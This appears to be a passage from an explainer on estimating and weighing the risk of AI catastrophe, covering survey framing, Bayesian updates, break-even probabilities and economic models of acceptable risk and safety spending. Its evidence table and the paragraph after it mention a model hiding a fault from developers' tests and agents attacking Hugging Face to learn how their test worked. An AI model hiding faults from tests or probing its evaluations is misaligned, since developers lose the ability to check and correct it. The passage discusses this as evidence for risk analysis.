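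The form of a question can distort small probabilities too. Suppose 1,000 people all think a risk is 1 in 100,000. If a survey asks them for a percentage, they should write 0.001%. If 100 of them round up to 1%, the mean answer is about 0.1%, a hundred times what anyone believes. If more than half round up, the median becomes 1%. Asking for odds of one in X avoids this problem, but few people have a feeling for the difference between one in ten thousand and one in ten million. An organiser could ask half the respondents for a percentage and the other half for odds. If the answers differed greatly, part of the result would come from the form of the question. A menu that stops at 0.01%, like the one in the calculator, has a similar effect, since anyone with a lower estimate has to choose 0.01% or decline to answer.

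### Why survival so far is weak evidence

The fact that AI has not caused a catastrophe yet should leave q almost unchanged. As in Ada and Cora's test, the effect of an observation depends on the likelihood ratio, the number by which it multiplies the odds of a hypothesis. No explosion has happened, so humanity's survival so far is about equally likely whether an explosion would end in catastrophe or not, and the likelihood ratio is close to 1. The post *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* makes this argument with more mathematics and concludes that even a thousand years of safe AI would not settle the question.

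That conclusion goes too far, because survival is evidence whenever the hypotheses give it different probabilities. If one person thinks today's AI has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe each year and another thinks the chance is 0.1%, the probability of twenty safe years is 36% on the first view and 98% on the second. Twenty safe years would therefore multiply the odds in favour of the second view by about 2.7. So survival can lower the estimate of s, the risk without an explosion, even if it doesn't change the estimate of q. Several safe years after an explosion would be strong evidence about q, but the forecast would no longer be needed by then.

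Forecasters can look for earlier evidence in smaller disasters. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) describes a project in which AI forecasters estimate the chance of losses of many sizes, from a billion pounds or a thousand lives up to a tenth of the world's population. The forecasters put the chance that AI kills about a billion people at under 0.5% by 2030 and under 5% by 2050. Nobody can check the largest forecasts soon, but the forecasts of smaller losses will produce a record, from which Harford thinks we might learn something about the larger risks.

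The link between small and large disasters is much weaker for AI than for asteroids, where the same physics governs small and large impacts. titotal points out in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that AI has caused too few deaths to establish a trend. Any trend would probably imply a very low risk of extinction, but it would describe present AI rather than the systems people worry about.

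Tests of whether people can control AI as it becomes more capable would be better evidence about q. Here is how Cora, who starts at 50%, might judge four observations:

| Observation | Chance if an explosion would end in catastrophe | Chance if it would not | Likelihood ratio | Cora's q afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another year with no explosion and no AI catastrophe | 0.99 | 0.995 | 0.995 | 49.9% |
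| An AI accident kills 1,000 people by 2030 | 0.15 | 0.1 | 1.5 | 60% |
| A fault that developers had removed returns in a more capable model, which hides it from their tests | 0.6 | 0.2 | 3 | 75% |
| A highly capable model passes up 1,000 chances to take forbidden access, in trials it can't tell from real work | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.25 | 20% |

The fourth observation would be hard to obtain. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to find out how their test worked, so developers can't assume that a model takes a trial for real work. If a model behaves well in all of 1,000 independent trials, its true failure rate is probably below 0.3%. But a million agents with one opportunity each could still produce up to 3,000 failures at that rate, and Cora would need to know whether people could contain them.

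People can also interpret the same evidence in opposite ways, as participants in the adversarial collaboration did with explosive economic growth. The post on unprecedented catastrophes recommends against giving a single figure for such risks, because reasonable starting assumptions lead to different answers and we can't tell from the data which is right. This applies to q for now, but better tests of control could narrow its range.

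### Signs of a weak estimate

According to Harford, the psychologist Philip Tetlock required forecasts to have an objective measure and a deadline. An estimate of AI risk is weak if it lacks either.

- It has no stated definition. Even "permanent loss of control" needs a practical test, such as fifty years without human control, and any such test will misjudge some futures.
- It has no deadline. According to Pinker, Alexander has put the chance that AI wipes out humanity at between one in five and one in three without giving dates. One in five over ten years means a risk of about 2.2% a year, while over a thousand years it means about 0.02% a year.
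- It doesn't specify what precautions it assumes. A commenter on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay gave the example of an asteroid that people would certainly deflect. The chance of extinction would be near zero, but only because they were going to act, so the low figure would be no reason to cancel the mission.
- It is a round number without a range. When Geoffrey Hinton gave his 10%, Harford notes, he added that nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate. The caveat is as important as the number. Rounding is fine, and 9.7% would be no better without evidence for the extra digit, but a reader needs to know whether 10% means 8% to 12% or 1% to 50%.
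- It comes with no account of what would change it. A forecaster who can't name an observation that would raise her estimate and one that would lower it, and say by roughly how much, probably hasn't connected her number to anything in the world.

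## Weighing how bad the outcome is against how likely it is

After estimating the risk of an explosion, a forecaster still has to decide what to do about it. The decision depends on how bad a catastrophe would be and how much a good explosion would bring. Even Ada's 8% risk comes to 640 million expected deaths when multiplied by the world's population.

### From deaths to future generations

A newborn and a 90-year-old count equally in that figure. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) puts the average remaining life of people now alive at 40 years, so Ada's expected loss is also about 26 billion years of life.

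It also assumes that every catastrophe kills everyone, although permanent loss of human control counts as a catastrophe too. Suppose that in half of Ada's 80 catastrophes everyone survives under AI systems that nobody can overrule. Expected deaths fall to 320 million. If she thinks losing control is 30% as bad as dying, the total is equivalent to 416 million deaths. A forecaster who expects the AI systems to treat people well might use a figure near zero, and one who expects misery might use one above 100%. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, count both extinction and permanent disempowerment as doom.

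Counting future generations changes the figure far more. If humanity would otherwise last another million years, with 8 billion people alive at a time and each living for 80 years, there would be 100 trillion future lives. 8% of them is 8 trillion, or 12,500 times the figure for people alive now. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, considered a much larger population, spread across the accessible universe. He argued that every year of delay in settling it loses a vast number of worthwhile lives, yet he concluded that utilitarians, who want the greatest total well-being, should put safety ahead of speed. If the settled universe would last a billion years, a year's delay loses about a billionth of its value. The delay is therefore worthwhile if it lowers the risk of losing everything by more than one in a billion. An encyclopedia entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Astronomical waste*,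 suggests calling the loss from extinction "astronomical stakes" to distinguish it from the loss from delay.

David Thorstad, who also argued against the singularity hypothesis, objects that such estimates assume humanity will be almost safe once it gets past the present danger. If the risk of extinction were 8% in every century, humanity would last 12.5 more centuries on average, not 10,000, which comes to 125 billion lives at 10 billion a century. Removing the 8% risk for one century would save 8% of those lives, or 10 billion, which is one century's worth. The answer would be the same at 2% or 20%, because a higher risk in every century also means a shorter expected future to save. Thorstad also doubts that future populations would grow to fill all the space available.

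The objection fails if a well-behaved superintelligence would make later centuries safe, as Bostrom hopes. But then the enormous numbers depend on a further prediction about what follows a good intelligence explosion, and Ada should also multiply by the probability that this prediction is true. Some people also deny that it is a loss if someone never comes to exist. On their view, the count includes only the people alive now.

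Governments may be unable to act on the larger figures even if those figures are right. In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley point out that the argument from future generations would justify extreme sacrifices by people today to reduce the risk, which a democratic government could not impose. They think ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports spending much more on preventing catastrophes.

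### The break-even probability

Expected loss covers only one side of the decision. Let G be the value of a good explosion and B the cost of a catastrophic one, both compared with a future without an explosion. An explosion is worth welcoming if

(1 − q)G − qB > 0, which means q < G ÷ (G + B)

If a catastrophe is nine times as bad as a good explosion is good, the threshold is 1/10. Ada's q is exactly 0.1, so she would be indifferent. Cora would welcome an explosion only if she thought the good outcome was at least as large as the bad one, and Ben only if he thought it was four times as large.

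The value of p makes no difference to this comparison. Including it multiplies the whole expression by p:

p × [(1 − q)G − qB]

A low probability p of an intelligence explosion makes both its possible benefits and its possible harms less likely, but it doesn't change whether the expected harms outweigh the expected benefits. The low probability is therefore not a reason to welcome an explosion.

The comparison depends on the alternative, since a future without an explosion also has some risk, s, of AI catastrophe. If Ada measures G and B relative to a perfectly safe future instead, the threshold becomes (G + sB) ÷ (G + B). With s at 0.02 and B at nine times G, it rises from 10% to 11.8%, which would be just high enough for her to favour an explosion.

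When people decide how much to spend on preparation, p matters again, because the preparation pays off only if an explosion happens. Turning a catastrophic explosion into a good one gains G + B, so lowering q by one percentage point is worth

p × 0.01 × (G + B)

If B is nine times G, that comes to 0.08G for Ada and 0.01G for Ben. Ada should therefore be willing to pay eight times as much as Ben for the same safety research, even though she is far less worried about how an intelligence explosion would end.

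### Whether to lower p or q

A speed limit on AI development would mainly lower p, and research on controlling AI would mainly lower q. The table shows what each kind of measure is worth to the three forecasters, again with B at nine times G and assuming that the first lowers only p and the second only q.

| | Ada | Ben | Cora |
|---|---|---|---|
| One point off p | 0 | 0.07G | 0.04G |
| One point off q | 0.08G | 0.01G | 0.05G |
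| Halving p | 0 | 0.35G | 1.00G |
| Halving q | 0.40G | 0.40G | 1.25G |

Ada gains nothing from lowering p, because at her q the expected benefits of an explosion equal the expected harms, so she should favour research. If her q were 0.05, lowering p by a percentage point would leave her slightly worse off. Ben gains seven times as much from lowering p by a percentage point as from lowering q by the same amount, because at his q nearly every explosion would be a disaster.

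The last two rows complicate this. Halving q is worth the same to Ada and Ben, because they have the same explosion risk, and Ben would slightly prefer it to halving p. So his choice depends on what is feasible. Halving p requires preventing 50 explosions in his 1,000 futures, while halving q requires averting catastrophe in 40 of the 80 explosions that he expects to end that way. If he thinks the second is much harder, he should favour the speed limit. If a cheap research programme could halve q, he and Ada should both support it.

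### How much risk economists would accept

All of this depends on the ratio of B to G, which so far is made up. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the economist Charles Jones (2023) estimates it from the value people place on their own lives. People in the United States value a year of life at about $250,000, or six times what an average person consumes in a year.

In Jones's first model, AI raises consumption by 10% for each year it runs, and each year carries a 1% chance of extinction. The 10% gain exceeds the expected loss of 1% of a year of life, which is worth 6% of a year's consumption, so people should let the AI run. If the annual risk is 2%, the expected loss is worth 12% and they should shut it down at once. Jones says he made up both risks to illustrate the trade-off.

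Even with the lower risk, people should stop at some point, because as they get richer, life becomes more valuable relative to further consumption. How soon they should stop depends on γ, a measure of how quickly additional consumption loses its value. If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, and people should run the AI for 40 years, which would make them 55 times richer but carry a one in three chance of extinction. If γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, and they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have taken a 4% risk of extinction.

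The second model is closer to the choice about an explosion because all the risk comes at the start. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year. The table gives the highest risk of extinction worth taking.

| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption at once | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite consumption, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
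| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 27% |

With γ at 2, even infinite consumption justifies a risk of only 7.1%. On Jones's scale, a year of life now is worth 6 and a year with infinite consumption is worth 7. If consumption would otherwise stay at today's level, G would be 1 and B would be 6, which gives a break-even probability of 1/7, or 14%. But after discounting, ordinary growth would deliver half of that gain anyway, which lowers the break-even probability to about 7%.

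Longer lives raise the limit so much because extra years of life don't lose value the way extra wealth does. Jones considers a fall in the annual death rate from 1% to 0.5%, which doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200. In his model, those added 100 years are worth far more than doubling a person's wealth.

These limits apply to q, not the product pq, because they concern the risk people would run if they went ahead. With γ at 2 or 3, Ben and Cora should reject an explosion in every case. Ada's q of 0.1 is too high if AI only makes people richer, but well within the limit if AI also halves the death rate.

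Giving more weight to the future can raise or lower the limit on acceptable risk. When Jones lowers the discount rate in the case of infinite consumption, with γ at 2, the limit falls from 7.1% to 3.1% if death rates stay the same, because extinction would destroy a more valuable future. If death rates halve, the limit rises from 30% to 91%, because every later generation gains from the longer lives. The rise to 91% is hard to accept, and it comes partly from holding the birth rate fixed, which means lower mortality makes the population grow faster forever. In a variant with a fixed number of births each year, doubling lifespans doubles the eventual population, and a utilitarian who doesn't discount the future would accept a risk of up to 50%.

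Houlden (2024) extends the simple model in Jones's *The AI Dilemma* by allowing people to pause to work on safety and the economy to grow without advanced AI. Both changes weaken the case for accepting a high risk.

Growiec and Prettner reach a much lower limit. They imagine a planner who acts for all of humanity and chooses between ordinary growth of 1.75% a year and letting AI take over the main decisions, which would bring growth of 30% a year if it goes well. With a discount rate of 3% and γ at 1.5, the planner accepts an immediate extinction risk of at most 0.28%. The limit rises to about 45% with γ at 1 and falls to about 0.001% with γ at 2.

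They also ask how soon extinction could come if it were certain to follow the takeover. With γ at 1.5, the planner would accept the takeover only if extinction came at least 196 years later. This is the same result, because a 3% discount rate gives everything after 196 years about 0.28% of the total weight. Anyone who thinks discounting should not make certain extinction acceptable has a reason to reject that discount rate.

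The gap between 0.28% and Jones's figures comes largely from how each calculation values life. Growiec and Prettner's results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times the amount below which life would not be worth living. With γ at 1.5, a year of life is then worth about 430 years of consumption, compared with six for Jones. Using Jones's value in their calculation, with nothing else changed, raises the limit from 0.28% to about 16%. His value seems the better starting point because it reflects what people pay to avoid the risk of dying. But that evidence comes from small risks to individuals, and people may feel differently about a risk to everyone.

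In Jones's models, a 10% chance that everybody dies is no worse than the certain death of 10% of people, since either way each person has a 10% chance of dying. Many people would think the first much worse. Growiec and Prettner suggest this aversion has an evolutionary basis, since survivors can have children to replace those who die, but extinction leaves no survivors. A forecaster who shares the aversion should raise B. Doubling B from nine times G to 18 times G lowers the break-even probability from 10% to 5.3%. Growiec and Prettner also warn that decision-makers, such as political leaders and the heads of AI companies, may be much less averse to this risk than the people they decide for.

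### How much to spend on reducing the risk

In a later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that people will develop advanced AI and asks how much they should pay to make it safer. The relevant number is now the overall chance of catastrophe, so p matters.

American agencies value a life at around $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than the country's annual output per person of about $85,000. If every catastrophe were fatal, avoiding Ada's 8% risk would be worth $800,000, more than nine years of output per person. For comparison, Jones notes that Americans gave up nearly 4% of a year's output during the Covid-19 pandemic in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%.

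If spending removes only part of a risk, people should spend less than eliminating the whole risk would be worth. In Jones's baseline, there is a 1% risk of extinction at the end of ten years. Unlimited spending could eliminate half of this risk, and spending one year's entire output would eliminate a quarter of it. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of output every year for the ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. This calculation places no value on future generations. Including one future generation the size of today's population raises the best level of spending to 29.5% of output a year.

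Nobody knows how effective safety spending would be, so Jones also ran the model 10 million times with different assumptions. Spending at least 1% of output was worthwhile in 65% of the runs, and spending nothing was best in 33%. Spending is worthwhile only if the first dollar buys more than a dollar's worth of expected life. By his rough formula, it buys about three dollars' worth in the baseline. If the risk were 0.1% instead of 1%, it would buy only 30 cents' worth, and people should spend nothing. They should also spend nothing if spending were a fifth as effective. So a government that accepts Ada's 8% still needs to know whether the research it could fund would work.

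Growiec and Prettner estimate how much people would give up to remove the risk completely. Even with γ at 1, they would give up 87.5% of their consumption every year, forever, to avoid a 10% chance of immediate extinction. This is less extreme than it sounds because consumption in that scenario grows by 30% a year, so the loss leaves people about seven years behind where they would have been, though the first few years would be very hard. The figure is also the most they would give up for complete safety, which may not be available.

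### Small probabilities of enormous losses

If a loss is large enough, even a tiny probability of it gives a large expected loss. Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment that Yudkowsky devised and Bostrom developed, shows the danger of relying on this calculation. An unarmed stranger asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to return tomorrow with a fortune. Pascal thinks there is a one in a trillion chance that the stranger is telling the truth. The stranger then promises a quadrillion times what is in the wallet. Pascal's expected gain is now a thousand times his loss, so he should hand over the wallet if he goes by expected value.

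One response is to ignore probabilities below some threshold. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon suggested one in ten thousand, roughly the chance that a healthy man of 56 would die within a day, a risk such a man does not worry about. Without a threshold, anyone who can name a big enough number can control a person who acts on expected value. It is also impossible to tell a chance of one in a trillion from one in a quadrillion, or to rule out that handing over the wallet is as likely to prevent the reward as to bring it.

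Ignoring risks below a threshold also causes problems, because small risks can add up. Suppose 20,000 laboratories each run an experiment with an independent one-in-20,000 chance of destroying the world. Every director could ignore the risk under Buffon's rule, yet the chance that at least one experiment destroys the world is 63%. The directors could agree to apply the rule to their combined risk, but each would then need to know what all the others are doing and which risks to count together.

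Another problem arises when gambles are compared in small steps. It seems reasonable to accept a 1% cut in the chance of winning if the prize becomes a thousand times larger. But someone who accepts every such offer will end up with almost no chance of an unimaginable prize, much as in Pascal's wager. To avoid this, she has to refuse an offer that is just as good as the ones she has already accepted. No rule avoids every awkward result, so a forecaster has reason to be uneasy about any argument that depends on probabilities this small.

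Ada, Ben and Cora do not need such an argument, because a risk of 8% or 25% is far above any plausible threshold. Even the 0.12% that the median sceptic gave after the adversarial collaboration is 12 times Buffon's limit, and people routinely insure their houses against smaller risks. Carrier's estimate of 1 in 10²⁰ would fall below the threshold if it were justified.

One person's action can have a tiny effect on a risk that is not itself tiny. Suppose a donation has a one in a billion chance of preventing a catastrophe that would kill 8 billion people. It saves eight lives in expectation, but a donor who ignores small probabilities would count that as nothing. If ten million such donations together lower the risk by one percentage point, ignoring each of them means ignoring an important reduction. Voters face a similar choice. The case is closer to Pascal's when nobody can say how the donation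 would help and the only reason to give comes from multiplying a guessed probability by trillions of future lives.

### Waiting

The choice usually includes having an explosion later, not just now or never. In his 2026 paper, Bostrom compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might cure diseases and reverse ageing. If people kept the death rate of healthy 20-year-olds for life, they would live another 1,400 years on average instead of 40. In the break-even formula, G is then 1,360 years and B is 40, so an immediate launch raises average life expectancy unless the chance that it kills everyone is above 97%. If the gain were only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

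The 97% limit is based only on average life expectancy. At that level of risk, everyone would almost certainly die, and the average would be kept up by a small chance of very long lives. Few people would take such a gamble. If the value of a life grew only with the square root of its length, the limit would fall to 83%, and it would fall much further if extra centuries soon became worthless. The calculation also ignores future generations. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* expected people to quote it as an argument for speeding up, even though it assumes away most moral and practical problems. A reply defends it as one part of a more complex view, without claiming it is the right view overall. The mathematician Olle Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, reads the paper as mostly favouring a rush to superintelligence, which he calls abhorrent in present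 circumstances.

The cost of delay to people alive now is real, though, and can be compared with what the delay achieves. At 170,000 deaths a day, a year's delay costs about 62 million lives, or 0.8% of the world's population. Suppose, generously, that a good explosion would end all of those deaths at once. Then a year's wait saves more existing people than it costs if it lowers q by at least this much:

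| | q now | Reduction that justifies a year's delay |
|---|---|---|
| Ada | 10% | 0.7 points |
| Cora | 50% | 0.4 points |
| Ben | 80% | 0.16 points |

Ben needs the least progress because he thinks most of the people who die during the wait would have died in the explosion anyway. The required reductions would be even smaller if medicine took ten years to improve after the explosion, or if most of the people who died during the wait had only a few years left even with better treatment.

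In Bostrom's models, safety improves gradually, and the best delay before launch is usually a few years at most, unless the starting risk is very high and safety progress is slow. A short wait is enough if progress is very fast. If it is very slow, waiting is pointless unless the risk is so high that launching is never worthwhile. Discounting the future at 3% a year lengthens the best delay because it reduces the value of the extra centuries, while assuming that life after the intelligence explosion is twice as good shortens it. In many scenarios, Bostrom favours moving quickly until the technology is ready and then pausing briefly before full deployment, though he warns that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good.

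Waiting can also be valuable because people learn more in the meantime, even if safety does not improve. Extinction is permanent, whereas people can end a delay whenever they like. Jones mentions research by Acemoglu and Lensman showing that delaying a transformative technology can be best if the damage it might do is irreversible.

Suppose Cora could decide whether an explosion happens, and values a good one at 3 and a catastrophe at −2. She breaks even when q, the probability that an explosion is catastrophic, is 60%. With q at 50%, going ahead now is worth (0.5 × 3) − (0.5 × 2), or 0.5. But she could first wait for the safety test she agreed with Ada. She expects the method to pass with probability 0.4, which would lower her q to 25%, and to fail with probability 0.6, which would raise it to 67%. If it passes, she goes ahead, which is worth (0.75 × 3) − (0.25 × 2), or 1.75. If it fails,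 q is above her break-even point, so she does not go ahead and gets 0. Waiting is therefore worth 0.4 × 1.75, or 0.7, so it is better than going ahead now if the delay reduces that value by less than 0.2.

The test has this value only because a failure would change Cora's decision. If she thought a good explosion was worth 20, her break-even probability would be 91% and she would go ahead whatever the result, so waiting for it would be pointless. Waiting also helps only if someone can stop others from going ahead in the meantime. If a rival company would start the explosion next month regardless, she would learn more about the danger from the test but could not avoid it.
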